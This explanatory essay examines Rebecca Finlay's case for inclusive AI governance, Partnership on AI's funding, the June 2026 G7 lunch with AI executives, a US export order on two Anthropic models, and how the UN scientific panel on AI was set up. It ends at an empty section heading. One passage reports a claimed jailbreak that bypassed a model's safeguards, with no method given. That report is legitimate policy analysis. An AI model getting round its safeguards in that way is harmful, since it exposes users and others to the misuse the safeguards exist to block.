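# Rebecca Finlay's Case for Inclusive AI Governance after the First UN Scientific Assessment of AI

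## What Finlay argued and whom she speaks for

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about who should write these rules. Rebecca Finlay advocates inclusive governance, in which the people and countries AI affects help make the rules, along with those who build it or hold power. She is the chief executive of Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups.

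Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) appeared on 1 July in Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and public policy. She mainly argues that no small group should set the terms for a technology that affects everyone. She proposes instead a body of independent science that countries build together and anyone can use.

Finlay was responding to two events. On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, held a working lunch with AI executives at Évian-les-Bains in France. The second event was the first assessment by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), published on the same day as her essay. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, had created the panel of 40 experts. Finlay thought the lunch looked like "a conversation between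 the powerful and the more powerful", with the rest of the world looking on, and she contrasted it with the UN Panel's report.

The Global Dialogue, the UN's new annual meeting on AI governance, was to open in Geneva five days later, and Finlay was to lead one of its sessions.

### The argument and its three proposals

Finlay does not number her steps, but the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI affects everyone, because it is changing workplaces, schools and homes.
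2. Either a few powerful people set the terms for it behind closed doors, or governments build an independent, international scientific foundation that policymakers and citizens everywhere can use to define responsible AI.
3. Shared science makes lasting action possible. Finlay's examples are civil aviation, for which governments founded an international agency in 1944, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.
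4. Policymakers lack such a foundation for AI. They are making consequential decisions with little transparency and without enough verified measurements, technical standards or evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do and how safely it behaves). Finlay likens this to regulating road safety with no speed limits, no crash tests and no agreed definition of a car.
5. The Geneva meeting should therefore end in a shared commitment to "rigorous, inclusive scientific consensus-building".

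Finlay defines rigour as analysis whose findings other people can test and challenge. She also wants the science to be transparent, so that researchers publish, debate and revise it, and she concedes that the result will be imperfect. She doesn't explain "inclusive" as clearly, and comes closest when she describes the UN Panel's researchers as coming from many disciplines and regions.

Finlay's argument is weakest where she presents private meetings and shared science as a choice. Governments can do both at once, and in the summer of 2026 they did, since all seven G7 countries are also members of the UN. A lunch of political leaders and a scientific assessment also serve different purposes, and an expert report does not by itself set terms for anybody. A more modest version of her argument still holds. If leaders and executives settle important matters in private, and nobody outside the room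 has reliable evidence about the technology, outsiders have little basis for challenging them.

Finlay also writes that public anxiety about AI's effects on work and communities is rising, but she cites no figure, survey or country. To show a rise, pollsters would have to ask comparable samples the same question in different years, and a claim about the public everywhere would need answers from well beyond rich countries. Her case does not depend on rising anxiety, because governments would need trustworthy measurements of AI systems even if voters were not anxious.

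Finlay draws three proposals from the fifth step. First, she wants governments to connect scientific efforts that have so far run separately, including a UK-funded report on AI safety, the Singapore Consensus on safety research priorities and a forthcoming report from the Global South. Second, she wants them to strengthen the institutions that already evaluate AI, by connecting the UN Panel with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes. Third, she wants them to build the infrastructure for open science, meaning research whose methods, data and results others can check and reuse.

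She gives the two new UN bodies separate jobs. The UN Panel assembles the evidence, and the Global Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers.

### Who takes part, and on what evidence

Finlay makes two claims in her essay, and a reader could accept either one without the other. The participation claim is that the people and countries AI affects should have a part in governing it. The evidence claim is that whoever governs AI should work from verified, published science.

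Broad participation in AI governance doesn't guarantee good evidence, or the reverse. All 193 UN members could negotiate a treaty on AI without a single reliable test of what AI systems do. Three governments with excellent laboratories could publish all their methods and data, and their evidence might be first-rate, but they could still write the world's rules by themselves.

The essay's title is about participation, but its proposals are nearly all about evidence. Including a report from the Global South would widen the range of evidence, and Finlay hopes that linking the institutes with the UN Panel will bring a more global understanding of what to measure. None of the proposals gives a share in decisions to anyone who lacks one, whether through a vote, a seat or a travel budget.

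Finlay connects the two claims through trust. She argues that AI will only go as far as trust takes it, and that trust grows from clarity, evidence and openly shared knowledge. This is a decent reason to publish evidence but a weaker reason to widen participation, because people often trust tests they didn't help design, such as car crash tests.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science, innovation, technology and telecommunications, supplied a better link a week later. She and Finlay chaired the Geneva session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 7 July. Under the programme note for the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, each such session had one chair from a member state and one from outside government, so Finlay held the non-government seat. According to the session's automatic transcript, Bogantes Zamora argued that concentrated infrastructure leads to concentrated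 evidence, because the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which benchmarks (standard tests) they accept and which languages they evaluate. If she is right, science from a narrow group can be rigorous and still miss what matters to everyone else. For example, a laboratory that tests a model only in English will not find out whether it behaves less safely in a language with little digital text.

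Finlay's opening remarks, in the same United Nations transcript, went further than her essay. She again asked for a stronger evidence base and for open science, and included the evaluation institutes in the first request. To the second she added stronger disclosure by private AI companies and independent checks on what they disclose. She also made a new, third request for a shared baseline of good practice, defined inclusively, against which the public could track progress. She told the session that a safety standard set by a few is neither accountable nor safe.

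The first half of that remark is easy to defend, since people outside a small group have few ways to hold it to account. The second half, about safety, needs another premise, because a small group could still write a very demanding standard. That premise could be one such as Bogantes Zamora's point that a small group overlooks some languages and risks.

By September, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora had called for a dedicated trust fund so that governments, researchers and civil society groups with less money could attend. They made the proposal in their Fortune article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), and modeled it on the fund that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The fund is a more direct answer to the July essay's title than anything in that essay. They also asked for a formal channel from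 the UN Panel into the Global Dialogue, and for a common safety baseline that starts from existing frameworks and human rights law.

### What Partnership on AI is

Before joining PAI, Finlay founded the AI & Society programme at CIFAR, a research organisation, according to Responsible AI UK's biography page, *Rebecca Finlay*. She has also held senior posts in civil society and industry. Her current job matters more for weighing the essay, because PAI has close ties to the companies whose power she wants to balance.

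Accounts of Partnership on AI's founding differ slightly. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), a consortium of large companies including Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes a coalition of people from technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions, and says the same six companies provided the original multi-year grants.

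Corporations still provided 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025, and philanthropy provided the other 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Revenue in 2024 was $9.02 million, 93% of it from contributions, according to the US tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*. PAI ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. It returned to a surplus in 2024.

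The MacArthur Foundation awarded Partnership on AI $800,000 in 2020 for general running costs over two and a half years. Partnership on AI (2026) announced another $500,000 in May from Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that includes MacArthur.

PAI has rules to keep corporate money from influencing its work. According to Partnership on AI's *Our Funding*, a funder can pay for a specific project with agreed outputs, but PAI treats its corporate partners' charitable contributions as general support, not tied to any project and with no goods or services in return. A company therefore can't use these contributions to pay for a report and expect a say in its conclusions. PAI expects each for-profit partner to contribute every year, but a company can still decide not to renew, and losing a large donor would hurt an organisation that ran five deficits in a row. That is a reason for caution,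 not evidence that any donor has threatened to withdraw.

The board is similarly balanced. Partnership on AI (PAI) says its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. If each half voted as a bloc, neither could outvote the other. Directors approve the overall research strategy and admit new partners, but they do not decide what individual projects conclude. In 2025 Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, chaired the board and Helen King of Google DeepMind joined it, according to the online edition of PAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

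The list of partners in that report runs to about 140 names. Several of them develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time:

| On PAI's partner list for 2025 | Not on the list |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Google and DeepMind | xAI |
| Meta | DeepSeek |
| Microsoft | Alibaba |
| Amazon | Moonshot |

Apple and IBM are also partners. Anthropic is not, although Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, is listed among Partnership on AI's directors in the 2017 filing on ProPublica, from before Anthropic existed. None of the five partners that Partnership on AI welcomed after the report is a frontier developer. They are a law firm, a research foundation, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, a library foundation and a group concerned with AI's economic effects. The missing Chinese companies are a gap for an organisation that describes itself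 as global, although Concordia AI and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy are partners. UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the UN Population Fund are partners too.

Finlay signed the essay alone, with her job title. She does not speak for PAI's partners, which include OpenAI, Meta and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Partners contribute to PAI's positions, but PAI reaches its own and no single partner can dictate them. Readers of Tech Policy Press would learn from the essay that she leads PAI and was to co-lead the Geneva session, but not that companies supply more than half of PAI's revenue. She should have mentioned this, since she was arguing against rule by governments and technology executives.

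PAI also has a stake in the remedy. On 6 July, the first day of the Geneva meeting, Partnership on AI (2026) announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a platform where organisations will document their efforts to make AI trustworthy. An annual PAI report will assess the entries. PAI describes the Hub and the report together as a global standard for judging whether AI systems are ethical, safe and trustworthy, and plans to open the platform to the public in spring 2027. Finlay mentioned the Hub from the chair the next day. Her view that the field lacks shared measurement may be correct, but if governments accept it, PAI will have a product to offer them. The Hub is also open to her own objection to standards set by a few, and much will depend on whether PAI checks what organisations report about themselves.

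### Access Now's resignation

PAI has been trying to practise inclusion since 2016, but one member, the international digital rights organisation Access Now, left after about a year, complaining that the attempt had failed. When it joined, Access Now wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it looked forward to helping create and enforce accountability mechanisms, and warned that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards.

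Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020. In its letter, it told PAI's leaders that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the organisation. It had not found that PAI changed the attitude of member companies or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected that members held such different views that PAI's work was of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It had concluded that PAI would never take that position.

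PAI's executive director at the time, Terah Lyons, replied through VentureBeat. She argued that changing how an industry behaves takes time, and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She saw early results in some incremental choices by corporate members, and pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw. She also cited work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most effect, and that it is not always the right body to take a stance.

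The reply makes a reasonable point about the pace of change but offers little evidence. Joining a technical challenge requires little of a company, and outsiders cannot check PAI's influence on companies it will not name. Lyons also confirmed that PAI had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies, although it had started an initiative on sharing prosperity more equally. Finlay's essay six years later addresses a very similar subject.

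None of this refutes Finlay's argument against governance by a few. She became chief executive only after the resignation, and her reasoning would be just as strong or weak coming from anyone else. Access Now's complaint that companies listened too little to everyone else supports her in one respect.

The episode does suggest a limit to what inclusion achieves. PAI was already inclusive by head count when Access Now left, since over half of its more than 100 members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition, and also the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans on it. An organisation that seeks consensus among those members will struggle to recommend a ban, however many campaigners it admits. Of those three campaign groups,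 only the ACLU is still on the 2025 partner list. Human Rights Watch, a member in 2020, is also missing. PAI's report doesn't explain why the groups are no longer listed, and the reasons may be mundane.

Finlay's hopes for the UN also rest on consensus, but on scientific consensus, which should be easier to reach. Researchers from rival camps can agree on how often a system misidentifies faces without agreeing on whether the police should use it. More evidence will not settle that second question, and the interests that divided PAI's members will divide participants again. The number of countries or organisations taking part is therefore a poor test of inclusive governance. Whether participants changed any decision is a more useful test, though harder to apply.

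## The G7 lunch with AI executives, June 2026

The lunch at Évian, Finlay's example of AI governance by a few, took place on the last day of the G7 summit. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Reporters could not attend, so outsiders know about the conversation from photographs, what participants chose to tell the press, and the remarks that the news site Axios confirmed for *New global order*.

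### Who was at the table

Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. The host, French President Emmanuel Macron, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. France had invited twelve technology leaders, according to The National (2026). Meta sent Alexandr Wang, and the other seven places went to smaller AI companies: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan, Synthesia from the UK and Sarvam AI from India. Before the lunch, The National named Vivek Raghavan as Sarvam's guest, while Quartz, using a Reuters list, named Pratyush Kumar.

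Macron (2026) said in his closing address, *G7 – Press conference*, that the leaders of five partner countries from outside the G7 (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) had joined the AI discussion. Finlay's picture of the rest of the world looking on is therefore a little too stark, since India alone has more people than the seven G7 countries combined. Still, the partners attended as guests rather than members, and China was not among them. Axios, Reuters and the Associated Press name no civil society group or independent researcher among those present.

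Kirton (2026), of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, counts the lunch as the second time that G7 leaders had met private-sector representatives in a formal session during a summit. His paper, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, identifies the first as Deauville in 2011, when President Nicolas Sarkozy, also hosting for France, brought in internet executives. Given that precedent, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) went too far in calling France's invitation to the AI executives "unprecedented" in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution. Kirton does, however, consider a session devoted only to AI to be new.

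Finlay called the lunch "striking", not unprecedented, so the Deauville session doesn't weaken her argument. Executives also sit with heads of state on a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch in early July.

### The US order of 12 June

Five days before the lunch, the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which gave the leaders a more urgent reason to talk to AI companies than the official theme.

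In April, Anthropic began sharing Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, with a limited group of organisations so they could repair their own systems. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). That month Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, for selected institutions.

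On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both models now needed an export licence. Axios, which broke the story in *Scoop* (2026), reported that the requirement applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, as the company noted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

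Later accounts of the order differ. Kirton wrote that Trump had signed an executive order cutting off anyone connected to other G7 members from America's best AI models. But a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter covered two models from one company. Kirton may have been thinking of an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, which set up voluntary early access for the government and ruled out compulsory licensing. His colleague Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, wrote that the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend the models, but the government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide to comply.

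The government and Anthropic also gave different accounts of the danger. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic understood the complaint to be about Fable 5. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the technique had found a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says the government gave only verbal evidence.

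This dispute supports Finlay's claim about evidence better than the lunch does. An independent laboratory could have tested whether other public models found the same flaws and published the answer. Instead, Anthropic's customers lost access to the models because of a finding they could not examine, and the main rebuttal came from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". Finlay's call for openness needs a limit here, because publishing a working jailbreak in full would help attackers. The laboratory could publish its conclusions and give the method only to developers and governments.

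The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that all of them were American. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day Finlay's essay appeared. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the company had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals.

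### What the executives asked for

At the lunch, the heads of the three leading laboratories all asked governments to do more together. The remarks that Axios confirmed compare with Finlay's proposals as follows:

| | Request | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | A forum to set globally accepted testing standards and analyse capabilities and risks impartially | "Nations", with no stated limit |
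| Hassabis | A standards body | The United States as leader, working closely with other democracies |
| Amodei | No splintering over the rollout of advanced AI | Democracies, as against authoritarian governments |
| Finlay | Connected scientific reports and testing institutes, and open science | All countries, through the UN |

Altman's request is the closest to Finlay's. He described much the same work that she gives to the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly had created ten months earlier. He also told the leaders that no single laboratory should make the decisions, which is close to the title of her essay. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are partners of PAI, so some shared vocabulary is to be expected.

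Altman and Finlay differ more over who should be included. The Reuters report *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules." Taken literally, that excludes everyone living under an authoritarian government, although AI affects them too. Finlay does not limit participation to citizens of the free world.

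She also asks the executives to let outsiders check their work, which none of the three offered to do in their published remarks. A company that welcomes impartial analysis can still control what the analysts see.

Hassabis's proposal is the furthest from Finlay's, because one country would lead. A practical argument for it is that the US government has legal power over most of the leading developers. But he made the proposal to allies that the US had cut off from two models less than a week earlier.

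The requests also suited the companies. Kirton observed that big technology firms don't want to meet eight different sets of national rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, told Chan that his company hoped to extend its "sovereign AI" partnerships, in which customers own their models and data, to every G7 country. Common standards could still be a good idea, but the companies' interest gives governments a reason to write the standards themselves.

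Before the summit, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected technology firms to leave with a package of voluntary commitments, Quartz reported. The leaders' two texts that deal with AI contain requests to companies but no pledges from them.

### What the leaders agreed

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements at Évian. None was about AI as such, though two deal with it in part.

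In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including for banks and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate". Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement, which does not list Brazil or India as supporters.

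The wording closest to Finlay's proposals is in the G7 leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors. Bitter quotes it as a unanimous agreement on "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, but the full sentence is narrower. The leaders wrote that science and evidence-based policymaking benefit from these things, with the stated purpose of measuring effects on minors' safety. They promised to support such research, but no government promised to share data. Even so, all seven governments, including Trump's, accepted for minors' safety what Finlay wants them to accept for AI generally.

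Tanner and colleagues noted that the leaders left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own framework for reporting on AI, which had been updated only a month earlier. Macron told reporters that the participants had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security, which was more ambitious than anything in the texts. Ministers were to finalise the platform in September.

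Much of the talk was about a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. According to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, representatives of several countries discussed it with US officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that Lutnick himself pitched it. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) described Macron as leading the talks on 17 June. All three accounts could be accurate if they describe different conversations.

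Macron predicted progress within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. Lutnick also used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter of 26 June, but only for American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls four days later, which removed the most urgent reason for the scheme. According to Chatham House, Anthropic was by then working with the government to extend Mythos to international partners.

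That did not settle the allies' worries. At a Brookings dialogue on 23 July, participants said many countries in a US-led supply-chain initiative still wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models. The US government had also asked developers not to show unreleased models to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests them, although the institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The US withdrew that request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

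Finlay's phrase about the powerful and the more powerful leaves out this division among the governments. Trump's administration could cut off the models, and most of the other leaders had come to ask it to restore access. On his way to the summit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counted some 46 countries that were already publicly funding about 135 AI projects of their own. Countries not at the lunch had even less influence, and Chatham House warned that a scheme for selected partners would increase their fear of falling behind in AI and cybersecurity.

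### Should everyone affected have a say?

Finlay's claim about participation applies the all-affected principle from political philosophy to AI. The principle holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. The political theorist Danielle Allen and her co-authors base their framework for governing AI on a related ideal, power-sharing liberalism, which holds that people should share in power as well as be protected by those who have it.

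The order of 12 June clearly supports the principle. Users in Nairobi or Berlin lost a tool, without notice or a right of appeal, because of a letter from a government they cannot vote out.

The principle is harder to apply in general. If AI affects everyone, as Finlay believes, then everyone has a claim to a say in nearly every decision about it, even the choice of a model's release date. No one can list the affected people in advance either, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Defenders of the principle can reply that people should have more say when they have more at stake, or that people can have a say through means other than a vote, such as a representative, a hearing, or published reasons that they can challenge.

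Finlay doesn't specify in her essay whether published reasons and evidence are enough or whether people need representatives, and this matters for her own remedy. A good UN report would do much to meet the need for reasons and evidence. But if people need representatives, the lunch is inadequate, and so is the UN Panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity and speak for no country.

Supporters of small groups can point first to speed. Allied officials were talking to Lutnick about access within three days of his letter. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, acknowledges in its study of Évian that changes in how the G7 works may make it more responsive, but also less legitimate and representative. It is doubtful how much the speed achieved in June. The controls ended after direct talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, in which Anthropic co-founder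 Tom Brown met Lutnick. Wingrove and Metz do not credit the G7 with any part in ending them.

A better argument for a small group is that it can include the people who control the technology. The UN's members could agree on a test for dangerous models but have no way to make companies comply. Chatham House considers even minimal global governance a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies, and both attended the lunch in Évian. But only the US government and a few companies had that control. Including the other six G7 leaders brought more views into the meeting but gave those leaders no power over Anthropic.

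Kirton argues for the G7 on the grounds that its members keep their promises. He puts their compliance with AI and quantum computing commitments from the 2018 and 2025 summits at 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the 2025 AI, quantum and digital commitments alone, he puts the average at 91% and the United States at 84%.

In its regular compliance reports, the G7 Research Group scores each member on each commitment it examines, giving 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It then converts the average to a scale from 0% to 100%. If every member only partly kept every commitment, the result would be 50%, so 74% does not mean that members fully kept about three in four commitments.

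The scores also measure only whether governments kept their promises, however modest. The finance ministers could comply with the Évian request to "further discuss" AI by holding a meeting. A high score is some evidence that a small group of governments will follow through, but it would be more persuasive alongside a comparable score for promises made at the UN. A high score cannot show whether the promises helped people in countries that had no part in making them.

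Bitter argues that the G7 has made itself the main forum in which leading economies and the most powerful AI companies coordinate, while excluding China. He leaves open whether such a forum can claim universal legitimacy. Under the all-affected principle it can't, because well over a billion people have no representative there. Anyone who wants the G7 to produce the "globally accepted" standards that Altman asked for can't defend the exclusion by saying that the group only makes rules for its own members.

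China's absence weakens the practical case for the G7 as well. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and by the end of June Axios judged that some of them rivalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Neither an American export licence nor a trusted partners scheme controls who uses these models. The G7 can talk to China when it wants to. On 11 June its members and partners held a video conference with Beijing about global economic imbalances, which Macron called the first such contact in over 20 years. The published guest lists for the AI lunch six days later included no Chinese official or company.

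## How the UN Panel was created, chosen and kept independent

The UN Panel's 40 members are two Chinese scientists, two Americans and 36 people from 35 other countries. Nine members are from G7 countries and eight are from Africa. By head count, the Panel is much broader than the group that had lunch at Évian. But head counts were a poor guide to inclusion at PAI, and the Panel's value to Finlay's argument depends on what governments created it to do and how independent it is.

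### What the General Assembly decided

In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, the think tank CSIS traces the panel to a 2024 proposal by a UN advisory body. The proposal was for a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, along with a regular policy dialogue. That September, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, UN members promised to set up both. Diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica then led eight months of negotiations.

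The result was resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025. These are the main terms in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

- The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity.
- They elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.
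- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
- Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment.
- The Panel publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it gives governments evidence they can use without telling them what to do. It can add shorter briefs on particular themes.
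- The Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and leaves out military uses.

The negotiators toughened the rule on conflicts of interest. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose them. But the Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It was stricter about money, asking for voluntary contributions whose details are public.

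Leaving out military AI removes a large part of the subject. The Panel can study how terrorists might misuse AI to make a biological weapon, but not how an army might, and it cannot assess autonomous weapons. If AI affects everyone's future, as Finlay writes, some of those effects will come through war, and governments have reserved military AI for other forums.

Governments also kept control over the Panel's future, including whether it continues to exist. Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly can reconsider the terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact, planned for its 82nd session in 2027.

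### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

Anyone outside the UN system could apply. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the post is unpaid, and applicants had to submit a form and a CV, both in English, by 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and roughly one in 65 got a place.

Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 people, 19 women and 21 men. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) dates the proposal to 4 February 2026.

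The published criteria were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions and sexes. Guterres also had to give "due consideration" to government nominees. The FAQ doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed the criteria or how much a government's backing helped.

The limits on nationality and affiliation are weaker than they look. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. Both of the Panel's American members are university professors, one of them retired, so the four must be listed under other countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke doubts that the Panel can keep out industry influence under these conditions. The resolution limits any one company to two seats, but it does not limit the industry's total.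 Unpaid service may also favour people whose employers will give them the time.

### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly usually makes appointments like these without controversy, but on 12 February the United States asked for a recorded vote on Guterres's list. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote.

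The US representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the Panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

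In her speech, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it preferred to work with like-minded countries (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). She also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

The objection about regulation does not apply to the Panel, which cannot set or enforce rules, so the United States cedes no authority to it. Lovelace's objection to the selection is stronger, because the UN has published little about how 2,600 names were narrowed to 40. Her worry about authoritarian influence is harder to settle. Four of the 40 members are from China, Russia and Iran, and a government can put pressure on a scientist who lives under its laws, even one serving in a personal capacity. But four members could not decide a conclusion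 by themselves, and excluding those countries would have made the Panel much less useful as common ground.

Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but expressed "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the Russian nominee, who specialises in AI regulation and ethics. The representative told the Assembly that, on the information available, Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this could be a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without rejecting the other 39 members. Ukraine abstained and joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel.

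Other states defended the list, for different reasons. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (2026), the bloc of developing countries that Oweke had represented. It regretted the call for a vote and asked for impartial scientific guidance that would help poorer countries develop their own technology. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Iran said that developing countries must be heard, and Mexico praised the balance of disciplines and regions. The EU and the UK focused on independence. The UK also asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

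### Did all 193 member states establish it?

Finlay describes the UN Panel as "established by resolution of all 193 UN member states". She is referring to the August 2025 resolution, not the appointments. The UN General Assembly's official record lists that resolution as "adopted without vote", which Spain's foreign ministry took as a sign of broad international support.

The United States could have objected to the AI resolution. At the same meeting, it requested a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no such request on the AI resolution. Six months later, the same US administration voted against appointing the panel's members.

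Still, passing a text without a vote shows only that no state in the room insisted on one. There is no count of which states were present, which were enthusiastic and which didn't think the matter worth contesting. A state can also let a text through while disliking parts of it. When the Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus, it warned other countries not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its main priorities. These included stronger provisions on capacity-building, a meaningful part in nominations, and a strong intergovernmental framework for the two new bodies.

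Oweke writes that governments could not agree on a full set of principles for the Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. They left the Panel to work out its own rules for weighing evidence and settling disagreements.

Finlay's phrase is therefore acceptable shorthand for how the Panel began, but it suggests that 193 governments actively endorsed the Panel, and no record shows that they did. "Established by the General Assembly without a vote" would have been accurate. By the time Finlay used the phrase, the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had voted against the Panel's membership and denied that the UN had any role in assessing AI.

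### How the Panel wrote its report

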